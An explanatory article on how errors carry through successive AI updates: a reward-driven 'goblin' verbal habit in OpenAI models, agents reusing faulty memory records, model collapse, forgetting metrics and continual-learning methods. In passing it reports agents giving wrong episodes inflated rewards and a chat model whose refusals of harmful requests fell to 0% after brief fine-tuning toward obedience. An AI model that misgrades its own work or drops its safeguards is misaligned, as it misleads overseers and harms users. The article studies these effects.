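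The training program applied that reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. The rates themselves can still differ greatly. If the rate doubles from 4% to 8% of answers with the instruction and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it, the habit has spread to both conditions but still looks specific to the instruction.

OpenAI describes a loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the verbal habit. The model then produces the habit more often, and some of its answers become examples for a later stage of fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit further. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

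### What the goblin evidence shows about cause

There is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words. The staff compared answers to the same task, so they could rule out the explanation that tasks which prompt mentions of goblins also earn higher scores. Training on such a reward would very likely make the words more common.

The evidence for the loop is weaker. The parallel rise without the Nerdy instruction appeared during training with rewards, and shared weights could produce it even if no outputs were reused. The examples in GPT-5.5's data show that the habit had entered the material for a later update, but not how much they contributed. Measuring their contribution would require training GPT-5.5 again without them. OpenAI reports no such run, nor one in which it changed only the reward.

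GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often after the company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Retiring an instruction does not alter the weights, so this drop only shows that fewer people were triggering the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses excluded from the comparison. The live instruction cannot explain that increase, so something in training must. The reward and the recycled answers are both possible causes.

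Removing the cause of a fault may not fix a model that is already in training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. One possible remedy is to redo the updates whose data came from a faulty model, but that is expensive for a fault this mild. OpenAI instead added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction prohibited the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless they were clearly relevant to the request. Such an instruction suppresses the symptom without changing the weights.

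Mentions of goblins are also very easy to find with a word search. A slight tendency to skip a check or to agree with the user could spread the same way, but it would be harder to find because no particular word marks it.

### Agents that copy their own records

Agent memory shortens the loop, since an output can become input for the next task. It also makes the loop easier to study, because an experimenter can replace a record without changing anything else. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, mostly running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The first wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records (2,392 tasks), the second planned the path of a self-driving car (2,000 tasks), and the third identified types of attack in network traffic (1,200 tasks). For each new task, the agent retrieved one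 to four records of similar past tasks and used them as worked examples.

The study compared four rules for what an agent stores in memory. Under the first, the memory stayed fixed at its initial 100 or 180 records. Under the second, the agent stored everything it did. Under the third, an automatic filter, a language model judged whether the work was good enough to keep. Under the fourth, a strict filter, the agent stored only work that was correct or, for driving, close enough to the true path. The scores are percentages of tasks completed successfully.

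| Storage rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Store everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Automatic filter | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Strict filter | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything was worse than learning nothing, and the difference was clear for two of the agents. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a tendency they call experience-following. The more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. As the memory grows, the agent finds closer matches and copies them more closely, whether or not they are right.

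The automatic filter helped a great deal on health records, which is surprising given how many wrong records it let through. It was little more than the agent's own signal that it considered the task finished. The memory grew from 100 records to 1,881, but at 31.35% accuracy the agent can have solved only about 750 tasks, so at least 58% of the records it added were wrong. When the agent stored everything, about 86% of the added records were wrong. On the driving task, however, the automatic filter left the agent worse off than a fixed memory.

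The strict filter, by contrast, used the true answers. Xiong and colleagues present it as a stand-in for human review, but human reviewers make mistakes and cannot check thousands of records cheaply. The gap between 31.35 and 38.86 is therefore best read as the gain from a perfect judge. That gain is within reach when results can be checked objectively, such as by running a program's tests. When the agent has to grade itself, its grading mistakes can also enter its memory and be reused. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites work by Asadolahi and colleagues in which agents gave wrong episodes inflated rewards and then reused them.

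The best evidence that the errors themselves did the damage comes from a control run with the driving agent. For every task, the agent retrieved the same past tasks as before, but the experimenters replaced its stored paths with the true ones. The agent did better with the true paths from the start. This gap widened over the run when the agent stored everything or used the automatic filter. With the strict filter the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own stored paths than with the true ones.

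A feedback loop would produce this widening gap, but part of it may have a simpler cause. A larger memory offers closer matches, which make true records more useful and false ones more harmful, even if the false ones are no worse than before. Copying can also do harm without a loop. When the experimenters added noise to the initial driving records and let the agent store nothing new, its performance still dropped quickly, within 500 tasks.

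### Deleting records, and what deletion leaves behind

Xiong and colleagues also tested a rule that deleted a record if the agent had used it at least about five times and the average quality of the resulting work was below a threshold. Together with the strict filter, this rule raised accuracy from about 38.9 to 42.65 on health records and from 63.33 to 67.67 on network attacks. Many of the deleted records came from tasks that looked similar to the new one but needed a different answer, so even a correct record can be a bad example.

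This rule also depends on an evaluator. When the automatic evaluator controlled both storage and deletion, accuracy rose by less than a point on health records and fell from 60.67 to 53.08 on network attacks. A weak evaluator can cause an agent to delete good records, which may leave it with a worse memory than if it had deleted nothing.

Many agents store records of their past work along with rules and summaries they infer from it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent follows a faulty rule, saves a record of what it did, and later infers the same rule from its records. Deleting the original rule after the agent has acted on it does not break the cycle, because the records made under its influence remain.

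One tested design keeps the raw records, works out fresh guidance for each task and then discards the guidance. In all four comparisons, discarding the guidance gave better results than storing it. On simulated household tasks, the gain was large for the weaker model, Llama-4-Scout (54.7% against 26.7%), and small for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next (96.0% against 92.7%). These results support discarding guidance, but they do not establish that stored guidance does worse because it reproduces errors. It might simply fit later tasks badly.

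Wang and colleagues looked for the cycle directly by flagging rules whose presence correlated with lower success. In most of the six settings, rules derived from work done under a flagged rule were flagged more often, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could also produce this pattern, because they lower the success rate of every rule an agent retrieves for them.

A single faulty record can last a long time. *MemDoctor* (2026) altered individual records in an agent's memory during long dialogues and tracked them through to the final answer. The alterations raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with a control edit. At the end, 80% of them were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. When asked to diagnose its own failure without being told that the answer was wrong, the model found no problem in two thirds of these cases, which is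 understandable because the answer agreed with the record.

Those errors were planted, but *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) studied errors that arose on their own. It examined tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with memory. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. In 20% the item itself was wrong, and in most of the others the agent had misapplied a valid item.

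### Errors that come from rewriting sound records

An agent that keeps rewriting its notes can introduce errors even when the original material is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it summarise the lessons in a memory that it revised after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons in a single pass over all the puzzles, it still solved every one.

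The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the damage. Each revision started from the previous version of the notes, so earlier mistakes could carry over. Zhang and colleagues found that the model merged lessons from unrelated puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. They distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting because the tasks never changed and the notes became wrong more than they faded.

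Stronger models reduce the problem but do not remove it. In a longer run, a coding agent could inspect, revise or delete anything in its own memory. With GPT-5.5, its accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so memory still helped at the end. Agents that could keep raw records did about twice as well on the puzzles as agents that had to summarise after every round. An operator can also test a change to the memory before adopting it, whereas these designs update the memory after every task without such a test.

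### Training on generated data across generations

The same loop has a longer history in the training of weights. Generative models degrade progressively when each generation trains on the output of the one before, which is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) gives the best-known account. The main cause of the collapse is sampling. Suppose a phrase makes up one in a thousand of the original examples, and a model that has learned this perfectly generates a thousand new ones. There is about a 37% chance that the phrase appears in none of them. If it is missing and the next model learns only from those examples, that model gives the phrase a probability of zero, so the phrase can never come back.

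Rare material therefore disappears first. Over many generations the range keeps narrowing until, in this simple setting, every example is the same. Limits of the network and the training method add further errors.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on a language model with 125 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next word) rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance degraded only slightly. This second result pointed to a remedy, although the paper became known for its warning about the future of training on web text.

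Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that earlier experiments had mostly replaced the old data at each generation, whereas new text on the internet accumulates alongside the old. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. The loss rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data.

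They also proved a version of this for linear models. Let C be the error after one round of training on real data. After n generations, the expected error is

replacing the data: C · n

accumulating the data: C · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the squared error is 10C under replacement and 1.55C under accumulation, where it never exceeds π²/6 times C, or about 1.645C. Under replacement, each model keeps all of its predecessor's error, as in the one-number model with s = 1, and adds new noise. Under accumulation, the data from generation i make up only 1/i of the total when they are added, so their noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

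The objection is sound but limited. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed original more than the value of human writing. Image models still got slowly worse with accumulated data, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses. The result also depends on how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term for an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would have given. In the linear model, ten generations' worth of real data would reduce the error to roughly a tenth of C, so an error of 1.55C is a poor result by the second definition.

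### Where the dispute stands

Much of the disagreement in newer work follows from this difference in definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model if synthetic data fully replace the real data, but finds that it is no longer unavoidable if even 1% of real data is kept. These results are compatible because a small share of real data can keep a model from drifting without letting it benefit from ever more synthetic text.

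Some of the dispute is real, however. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers have proved that training remains stable if enough real data stay in the mixture, while others argue that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that the severe results rest on strong assumptions and that the effect may be weaker in realistic training. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that successive learners can settle on a stable, well-structured set of data instead of degrading it, though the networks it studies are far simpler than a language model.

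Recent remedies mostly change what enters the next round of training. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes the training loss so that it ignores words the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are likely to be machine-made. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a model generates new questions, a strong and verified labeller answers them, and the developer trains on all the data gathered so far. Each round starts again from the same base model, so no round starts from an earlier round's faulty weights. Earlier rounds can still influence which questions the later ones contain.

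Verification does the same job here as the strict filter did for agents, and it has the same limit. As *SynthSentry* (2026) points out, the remedies assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has correct labels. A developer who collects text from the web may have none of these. Controlling the loop is not always enough either. OpenAI could filter out the creature words only after its staff knew which words to look for.

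## Measuring forgetting and telling it apart from inherited error

To find out what a sequence of updates has done to a system, a developer can test it on every task after every update and keep all the scores. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, put these scores in a table called R. The entry R(i, j) is the score on task j after update i, measured on test examples that the system never trains on. For three invented tasks, the table might look like this:

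| After update | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (learning A) | 0.90 | | |
| 2 (learning B) | 0.70 | 0.88 | |
| 3 (learning C) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Each column shows one task's score after each update. Update 2 lowered A's score by 0.20. Update 3 restored half of that but lowered B's score by 0.28.

### Summarising the table

Backward transfer is the average change in the earlier tasks' scores, from the update that taught each task to the last update:

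backward transfer = [(0.80 − 0.90) + (0.60 − 0.88)] / 2 = −0.19

A negative value means later learning hurt earlier tasks more than it helped them. The full table is worth keeping because the −0.19 does not show that update 2 hurt A and update 3 partly repaired it.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting as the drop from a task's best score before the latest update to its score after that update. In the table above, A and B both scored highest just after the system learned them, so average forgetting is 0.19. The two measures differ when a task's score rises before it falls. For a task that scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after four updates, forgetting is 0.3, but the change since the first score is only −0.2.

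Neither measure shows how well the system worked along the way. To measure that, a developer can average the scores of all tasks learned so far after each update (0.90, 0.79 and 0.75 here) and then average those results, which gives 0.81. If update 2 had lowered A to 0.30 instead of 0.70 and the last row had stayed the same, backward transfer and forgetting would not change, but the average over the whole sequence would fall to 0.75, reflecting the poor service users had before the last update.

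A system can also avoid forgetting by learning little. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks made of rotated handwritten digits. Giving each task its own small network produced no forgetting, but average accuracy at the end was only 0.56. Their method, which uses stored examples from old tasks, reached 0.86 with a backward transfer of +0.05.

Measured forgetting also depends on how the test is scored. Suppose a system learns the ten digits two at a time. If the test tells the system which pair a digit belongs to, a guess is right half the time. Otherwise the system must choose among all the digits learned so far, and by the end a guess is right only a tenth of the time. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) argues that the usual forgetting measure ignores this growing difficulty and so misrepresents how the model has changed.

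### A task that the system never learned well

Forgetting is the drop from a system's earlier score on a task, so a task that the system learned badly from the start shows none. If B had scored 0.60 after update 2 and 0.60 again after update 3, its forgetting would be zero. The low score might result from an error inherited from a corrupted episode A, but B might also be hard, or the method might protect A so strongly that the system cannot learn much else.

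Chaudhry and colleagues propose a measure called intransigence for such cases. They train a reference model on the data from all tasks so far together, then subtract the sequential system's score on the newest task from the reference model's. If the reference model scored 0.88 on B and the sequential system scored 0.60, the intransigence would be 0.28. Intransigence measures the size of the shortfall but doesn't show what caused it.

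Some inherited errors barely lower the score, such as the colour bias that Lee and colleagues tracked to the tenth task. The developer therefore needs to test directly for the suspected fault, and can record the results in a second table.

### Running the sequence again

The direct test for inherited error is the pair of runs that defines dependence. The developer can start the second run from the checkpoint saved just before the suspect episode, correct that episode or leave it out, and repeat the later updates. This run produces its own table. In this invented example, the suspect episode is the one that taught task A:

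| Run | B after update 2 | B after update 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| With episode A corrected | 0.85 | 0.72 |

B's score falls by 0.10 in the first run and 0.13 in the second, so forgetting affects B whether or not episode A is sound. The 0.25 gap between the runs after update 2 is the inherited error. The original table would have shown only the 0.10 drop.

Correcting a faulty episode isolates the effect of the fault better than leaving the episode out, which also discards what a sound episode would have taught. In the earlier one-number model, the corrupted run ended at 4.75. Correcting the second target from 10 to 2 gives 2.75, while skipping the second update gives 2.5. When nobody knows the right labels, the developer has to leave the episode out and can learn only whether it did more harm than good.

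The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. Leaving out the first of 100 updates means repeating the other 99, and testing each update in turn means repeating 4,950 updates in total. Results also vary by chance between runs, so measuring a small gap requires repeated runs and a confidence interval, which multiplies the total. The test also requires the old checkpoints and data. It takes much less compute for agent memory, which needs no retraining.

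### Cheaper estimates of what an episode did

Influence estimates try to predict the result of a rerun without doing it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, start from the effect of removing one example from the one training step that used it. With a constant step size η, the standard approximation is

change in test loss ≈ η · g_testᵀ · M · g_removed

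Here g_removed is the removed example's gradient at the step that used it, and g_test is the gradient of the test loss at the final weights. M carries the effect of the removal through the later steps. It is the product of one factor, I − ηH, for each of those steps, where H is the curvature of the loss at that step and I is the identity matrix. In the one-number model, each factor is 1 − a, the rate at which errors faded.

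The one-number model also shows how the approximation can fail. Suppose the developer wants to know how removing the corrupted second episode would affect the loss on the third target, 4, where the loss is ½(w − 4)². The removal moves w by −2.25, and the gradient at the final w of 4.75 is 0.75, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.69. The loss can't fall that far, because it starts at 0.28 and can't be negative. It actually rises to 1.13, because w overshoots the target and ends at 2.5. The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly with the weights, which is reasonable for one example among millions but not for an episode that moves the weights a long way. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines the sources of this error. Influence estimates are therefore better for choosing which episodes to rerun than for replacing the rerun.

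The order of training matters for this choice. Older influence functions use only the final model, so they give two identical examples the same score regardless of when each appeared in training. Wang and colleagues applied their estimate to a language model with 410 million weights. Training examples had a high influence on the final model for a very brief period at the start, then a low influence for a long time, and then a gradually rising influence towards the end. An early example also mattered less if later examples had similar content.

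A developer can instead rerun the sequence on a smaller scale, with a smaller model or less data. This can show that an error passes from one update to another, but the amount of error that remains may be different at full size. In the experiments on poisoned early training text, for instance, results from the smallest model would have poorly predicted those from the larger ones.

### Knowledge that is hidden rather than lost

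A score can also fall without the model losing knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that models often keep the knowledge an old task needs but stop applying it to that task, for instance because they no longer answer in the expected form. The paper calls this spurious forgetting.

Researchers trained a model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as birthdays and employers, so that they could control exactly what it knew. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and after that to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

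To test whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues took saved checkpoints, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so this training could restore the habit of answering but could not teach the missing facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final one, which scored only about 20% without the extra training. The final checkpoint had appeared to lose about 80 points, but brief retraining recovered all but about 4 of them. If anything, this comparison understates the recovery, because the recovery test required the whole answer to be right, while the scores without retraining counted only the first token.

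They found a similar pattern in safety training. The chat model LLaMA-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that taught it absolute obedience, its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the model had kept its earlier safety training, because ten refusals might teach a general habit of refusing from scratch, whereas practice on some people's birthdays can't teach it other people's. The recovery test suggests only that the repair may take little training, and a model deployed before the repair would comply with harmful requests.

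In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found forgetting that partly reversed. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on biographies of new people whose facts overlapped only with B's. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the new biographies continued, even though that training included nothing from A. Recall then slowly declined and did not recover again.

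They explain this with a small model in which each fact links a subject to an answer. The network's representations of all subjects share a common part. If the new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, training shifts every representation towards that half, and the network favours those answers over the answers to A's facts. But the differences between A's facts survive. Even at the lowest point, the network still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half of the vocabulary for most of A's facts. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one subject from another. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shift starts to interfere with them too, and further training reverses it. Smaller changes to individual facts keep building up and cause the lasting decline.

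The timing of a test can therefore determine whether it finds a severe or a mild loss. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that R can have more rows than tasks if the developer also tests during each update, which would reveal such a collapse and recovery. Finer scores also help, because accuracy does not change until the right answer loses first place. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) proposes tracking the rank of the right answer and the model's confidence in it, which can show a decline before any answer becomes wrong.

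### Forgetting in the post-training of language models

Post-training covers the stages after a language model's broad early training, such as learning to follow instructions. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such stages in almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. They tracked individual questions because learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another.

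Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly before training and 75% afterwards. The 5-point drop may combine 10% of questions going from right to wrong with 5% going from wrong to right. Some of these changes are due to luck. If the model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know, its 20% of wrong answers imply about 6.7% of lucky right ones before training. A quarter of those would be wrong afterwards, or about 1.7% of all questions. Subtracting this from both figures leaves 8.3% forgotten and 3.3% gained. The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. A model that tends to repeat its guesses would produce fewer lucky changes, so the correction would subtract too much.

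Instruction tuning of the Qwen2.5 models caused moderate forgetting by this measure:

| Model size (weights) | Known before | Forgotten | Share of known material forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 50.2% | 8.5% | 17% |
| 7 billion | 58.6% | 8.2% | 14% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 8.0% | 11% |
| 32 billion | 72.3% | 6.7% | 9% |

Forgetting varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. The 14-billion-parameter model forgot 23.4% in general knowledge but 4.5% in science and technology. Across the study, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and training a base model for reasoning often brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Harmon and colleagues conclude that common post-training does less damage than earlier research on continual learning suggested.

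They also found many false alarms of the kind that Zheng and colleagues describe. Some models trained on code wrote their answers inside a program or gave a number where the test expected a letter. When Harmon and colleagues tested base models specialised for code, forgetting appeared large with a plain chat prompt but was much smaller when the prompt included worked examples of the expected format. Reading the answers marked wrong, or asking again with a clearer format, is therefore an easy first check before a full recovery test.

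### Whether agents gain from their own history

An agent with written memory needs similar tests because its reliability can change after deployment even if nobody retrains it, as Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*.

The choice of tasks strongly affects what a test can detect. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks built so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later with ordinary sequences that didn't guarantee this. The ordinary sequences hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed more clearly which designs learned. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm.

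*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures what an agent gains from experience by running it twice on the same problems, once with its history and once starting fresh each time. The fresh run is like a rerun that leaves out the whole past instead of one episode. The paper reports the gain as a share of the possible improvement. An agent that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, where the maximum is 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

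The benchmark covers six areas, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker against opponents with exploitable habits. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables are renamed halfway through, so it has to learn the layout and then discard part of what it learned.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gain, 25.4%, when given the full transcript of its earlier work. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad it had to maintain itself. The notepad gave the largest gain of any system in sales forecasting, but in poker it reduced the model's total reward from about 317 without any history to 115. A negative gain like this shows that the accumulated history hurt performance, but not which episode was responsible.

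The results of Asawa and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that keeping the full transcript works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the transcript gained 20.1% and the memory system Mem0 gained 20.2%, at almost the same cost. Another memory system, ACE, gained only 8.6% at more than three times the cost. The researchers also ran the version without history only once per task and system, which adds noise to every gain.

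*SCLATE* (2026) reports results more favourable to memory. In its tests of ten models, every form of memory beat having none. But an added memory system did worse than the agent's built-in memory in 11 of 50 comparisons, so a developer who adds one needs to compare it with the built-in memory as well as with no memory.

Changing one part of the memory system at a time can help locate the harm. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) limited a code-repair agent to retrieving skills learned on the same family of tasks, and kept everything else the same, including the stored skills. Average performance over 12 rounds rose from 0.713 to 0.816, so skills from one family had been interfering with work on another. In a larger set of runs with tasks in random order, separate memories beat a shared one by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its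 memory by 0.055, which means the shared memory did slightly worse than no updates at all.

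## Choosing how to update without protecting errors

A developer who finds forgetting can reduce it by changing how the system trains on each new task. The older methods fall into five families: replay, penalties on changing important weights, distillation from the old model, projection of updates, and separate modules. Each uses the old data or the old model to determine what the system should keep, so it protects their mistakes as much as their sound knowledge. The choice of method therefore also depends on how much the developer trusts the earlier training.

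### Replay

At each training step, replay combines a batch of new examples with a batch from the buffer and minimises

loss on new examples + λ · loss on stored examples

The constant λ sets how much the stored examples count. These examples provide some of the correction that a shuffled mix of tasks would. But they add computation to each step, and the developer has to store old data, which may not be possible if there is too much of it or data rules forbid it.

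Replay can still be much faster than retraining on all the data. Samuel and Ahmed (2025) tested several methods on engineering design data in *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems*. On several of their benchmarks, replay performed about as well as full retraining and cut training time by nearly half.

Accuracy depends heavily on buffer size. In *Perturbing to Preserve*, Zhou, Gao and Xu (2026) trained networks on image streams in which each image appeared only once. On CIFAR-100, plain replay reached 12.0% accuracy with a buffer of 200 images (about two per class), 16.6% with 500 and 25.1% with 1,000.

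Replay also leaves much of the old knowledge fragile. Zhou and colleagues found that a network could classify an image correctly and then get it wrong within 50 or 100 training steps, although its weights had barely moved. They explain this with the margin, which is the right class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. Dividing the margin by its slope, or how steeply it changes with the weights, gives roughly the smallest weight change that can flip the answer. With a margin of 0.2 and a slope of 4, a change of about 0.05 is enough.

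Their remedy makes these slopes gentler and pulls the network towards a running average of its past weights. With 500 stored images, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 16.6% to 31.6%. An existing method that combines replay with distillation from a running average reached 29.2%, so the averaging probably accounts for much of the gain.

A fixed amount of replay doesn't protect all old material equally. *Replay on Demand* (2026) reports that when language models continued pretraining on new text, fixed replay reduced forgetting overall, but the kinds of text forgotten most without replay were usually still forgotten most with it. The paper's method adjusts both the amount of replay and the sources it draws on, concentrating replay where forgetting is worst.

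*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) reports trials in which a physical robot learned to assemble food in four steps, then learned further tasks. With ordinary sequential training, the robot skipped the steak after learning one more task and completed none of the steps after learning four more. With replay of either stored or generated examples, it still completed the food assembly after learning four more tasks, but less precisely. In some trials it dropped the fried egg on the way or released the cheese at the edge of the bread.

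### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples once training on a task has ended. The program saves each weight's value after task A, written w*_i, and estimates its importance, F_i. Training on task B then minimises

L_B(w) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (w_i − w*_i)²

where L_B is the loss on B and the sum runs over all the weights. F_i is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's outputs as that weight changes, so it is large when a small change would alter the outputs a lot.

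Suppose B alone would move each of two weights from 0 to 1, with a curvature of 1. With λ = 1, a weight of importance 9 moves only to 0.1, while a weight of importance 0.25 moves to 0.8.

EWC stores two extra numbers per weight. Its main weakness is that it penalizes changes to each weight separately. In the earlier example where two features of task A always have the same value, both weights have an importance of 1. Raising both by 0.6 increases A's loss by 0.72, whereas raising one and lowering the other by 0.6 leaves it unchanged. EWC's penalty is 0.36 in both cases, which is too small for the harmful change and unnecessary for the harmless one.

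*Regularization-based Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Discrete Manufacturing* (2021) applied EWC to an industrial problem, training networks to spot faults in a sequence of five factory tasks. Without protection, accuracy on a task collapsed soon after training moved to the next one. EWC reduced the decline considerably. A variant called Online EWC ended with an accuracy of about 0.8 on all five tasks.

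### Distillation from the old model

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. To prevent forgetting, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the old model, runs the training inputs through it, and adds a penalty when the new model's predictions differ from the copy's. This penalty protects the network's behavior while leaving its weights free to change, so it matches what the developer cares about more closely than EWC's penalty does.

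The simplest version, Learning without Forgetting, uses only the new task's inputs, so it needs no buffer. However, it requires a second copy of the model and an extra pass through that copy at each step. It also protects old behaviour only to the extent that the new inputs elicit it. For example, if the old model was trained to recognise handwritten digits and every new input is a photograph of an animal, the copy's outputs carry little information about digits.

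Distillation also usually needs a clear boundary between tasks, because the developer has to decide when to save the copy. Zhou and colleagues point out that a continuous stream may have no such boundary. A running average of the weights avoids this problem because the program updates it at every step.

### Projecting updates away from old tasks

Projection removes the part of each training step that would affect old tasks. In the earlier example, where task A used only the first of two features, training on B would then change only the second weight and reach the harmless solution.

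When there are many features, the program estimates the main directions that each old task uses and removes the components of later gradients that lie along them. This takes little memory. If a layer has 1,000 features and old tasks occupy 50 directions, the program stores 50,000 numbers. A buffer of 10,000 examples, stored as features, would require storing 10 million.

The estimate is never perfect, so some forgetting still occurs. In Störk's formula, the expected forgetting from noisy training steps grows with the number of steps and with the square of the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions. Halving a small angle therefore cuts this forgetting to about a quarter of its previous level. In deep networks, the directions also drift as the features change. If the program keeps only the old estimates, it treats a drifted direction as new and gradually runs out of free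 directions. Störk updates the estimates continually to avoid this.

Full projection also prevents useful sharing, because it blocks helpful updates as well as harmful ones in the protected directions. Störk's method, igfa, blocks a direction only when the new task conflicts with the old one there. In his simulations, sharing gave lower losses than separation when the similarity of the two tasks' targets was above about 0.26, and higher losses below that. On a benchmark of dissimilar digit tasks, igfa reached about 0.98 accuracy with almost no forgetting, which matched but did not beat the best existing method that doesn't use replay. The selective rule should matter more when some of the tasks are similar.

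### Separate modules and adapters

A developer can also give each task its own weights. For large models this usually means an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original model stays frozen. Training a new adapter can't damage an old one. However, storage grows with the number of tasks, the system has to select the right adapter for each input, and training on one task can't improve another. This last limit can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did for Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's separate digit networks.

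An adapter does not isolate tasks if every task trains the same one. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tested LoRA, the most common type of adapter, which adds a compact correction to the model's existing weight matrices. After the model learned new facts with LoRA, its score on NaturalQuestions, a test of general knowledge, fell by 71%, compared with 89% after training all the weights.

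### Updating only a few memory slots

The same study tested a method that falls between shared and separate weights. Its model has memory layers, which are large tables of trainable slots, and each input activates only a few slots. Before the update, the program finds the slots that the new facts activate often but ordinary training text seldom does, and then trains only those. The score on NaturalQuestions fell by 11%, while the model learned as much new material as with the other two methods.

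An original score of 0.40, for example, would fall to about 0.36 with sparse memory, 0.12 with LoRA and 0.04 with full training. The comparison covers two question-answering tasks, in which the new material consists of separate facts. A new skill that uses many memory slots at once may be harder to confine.

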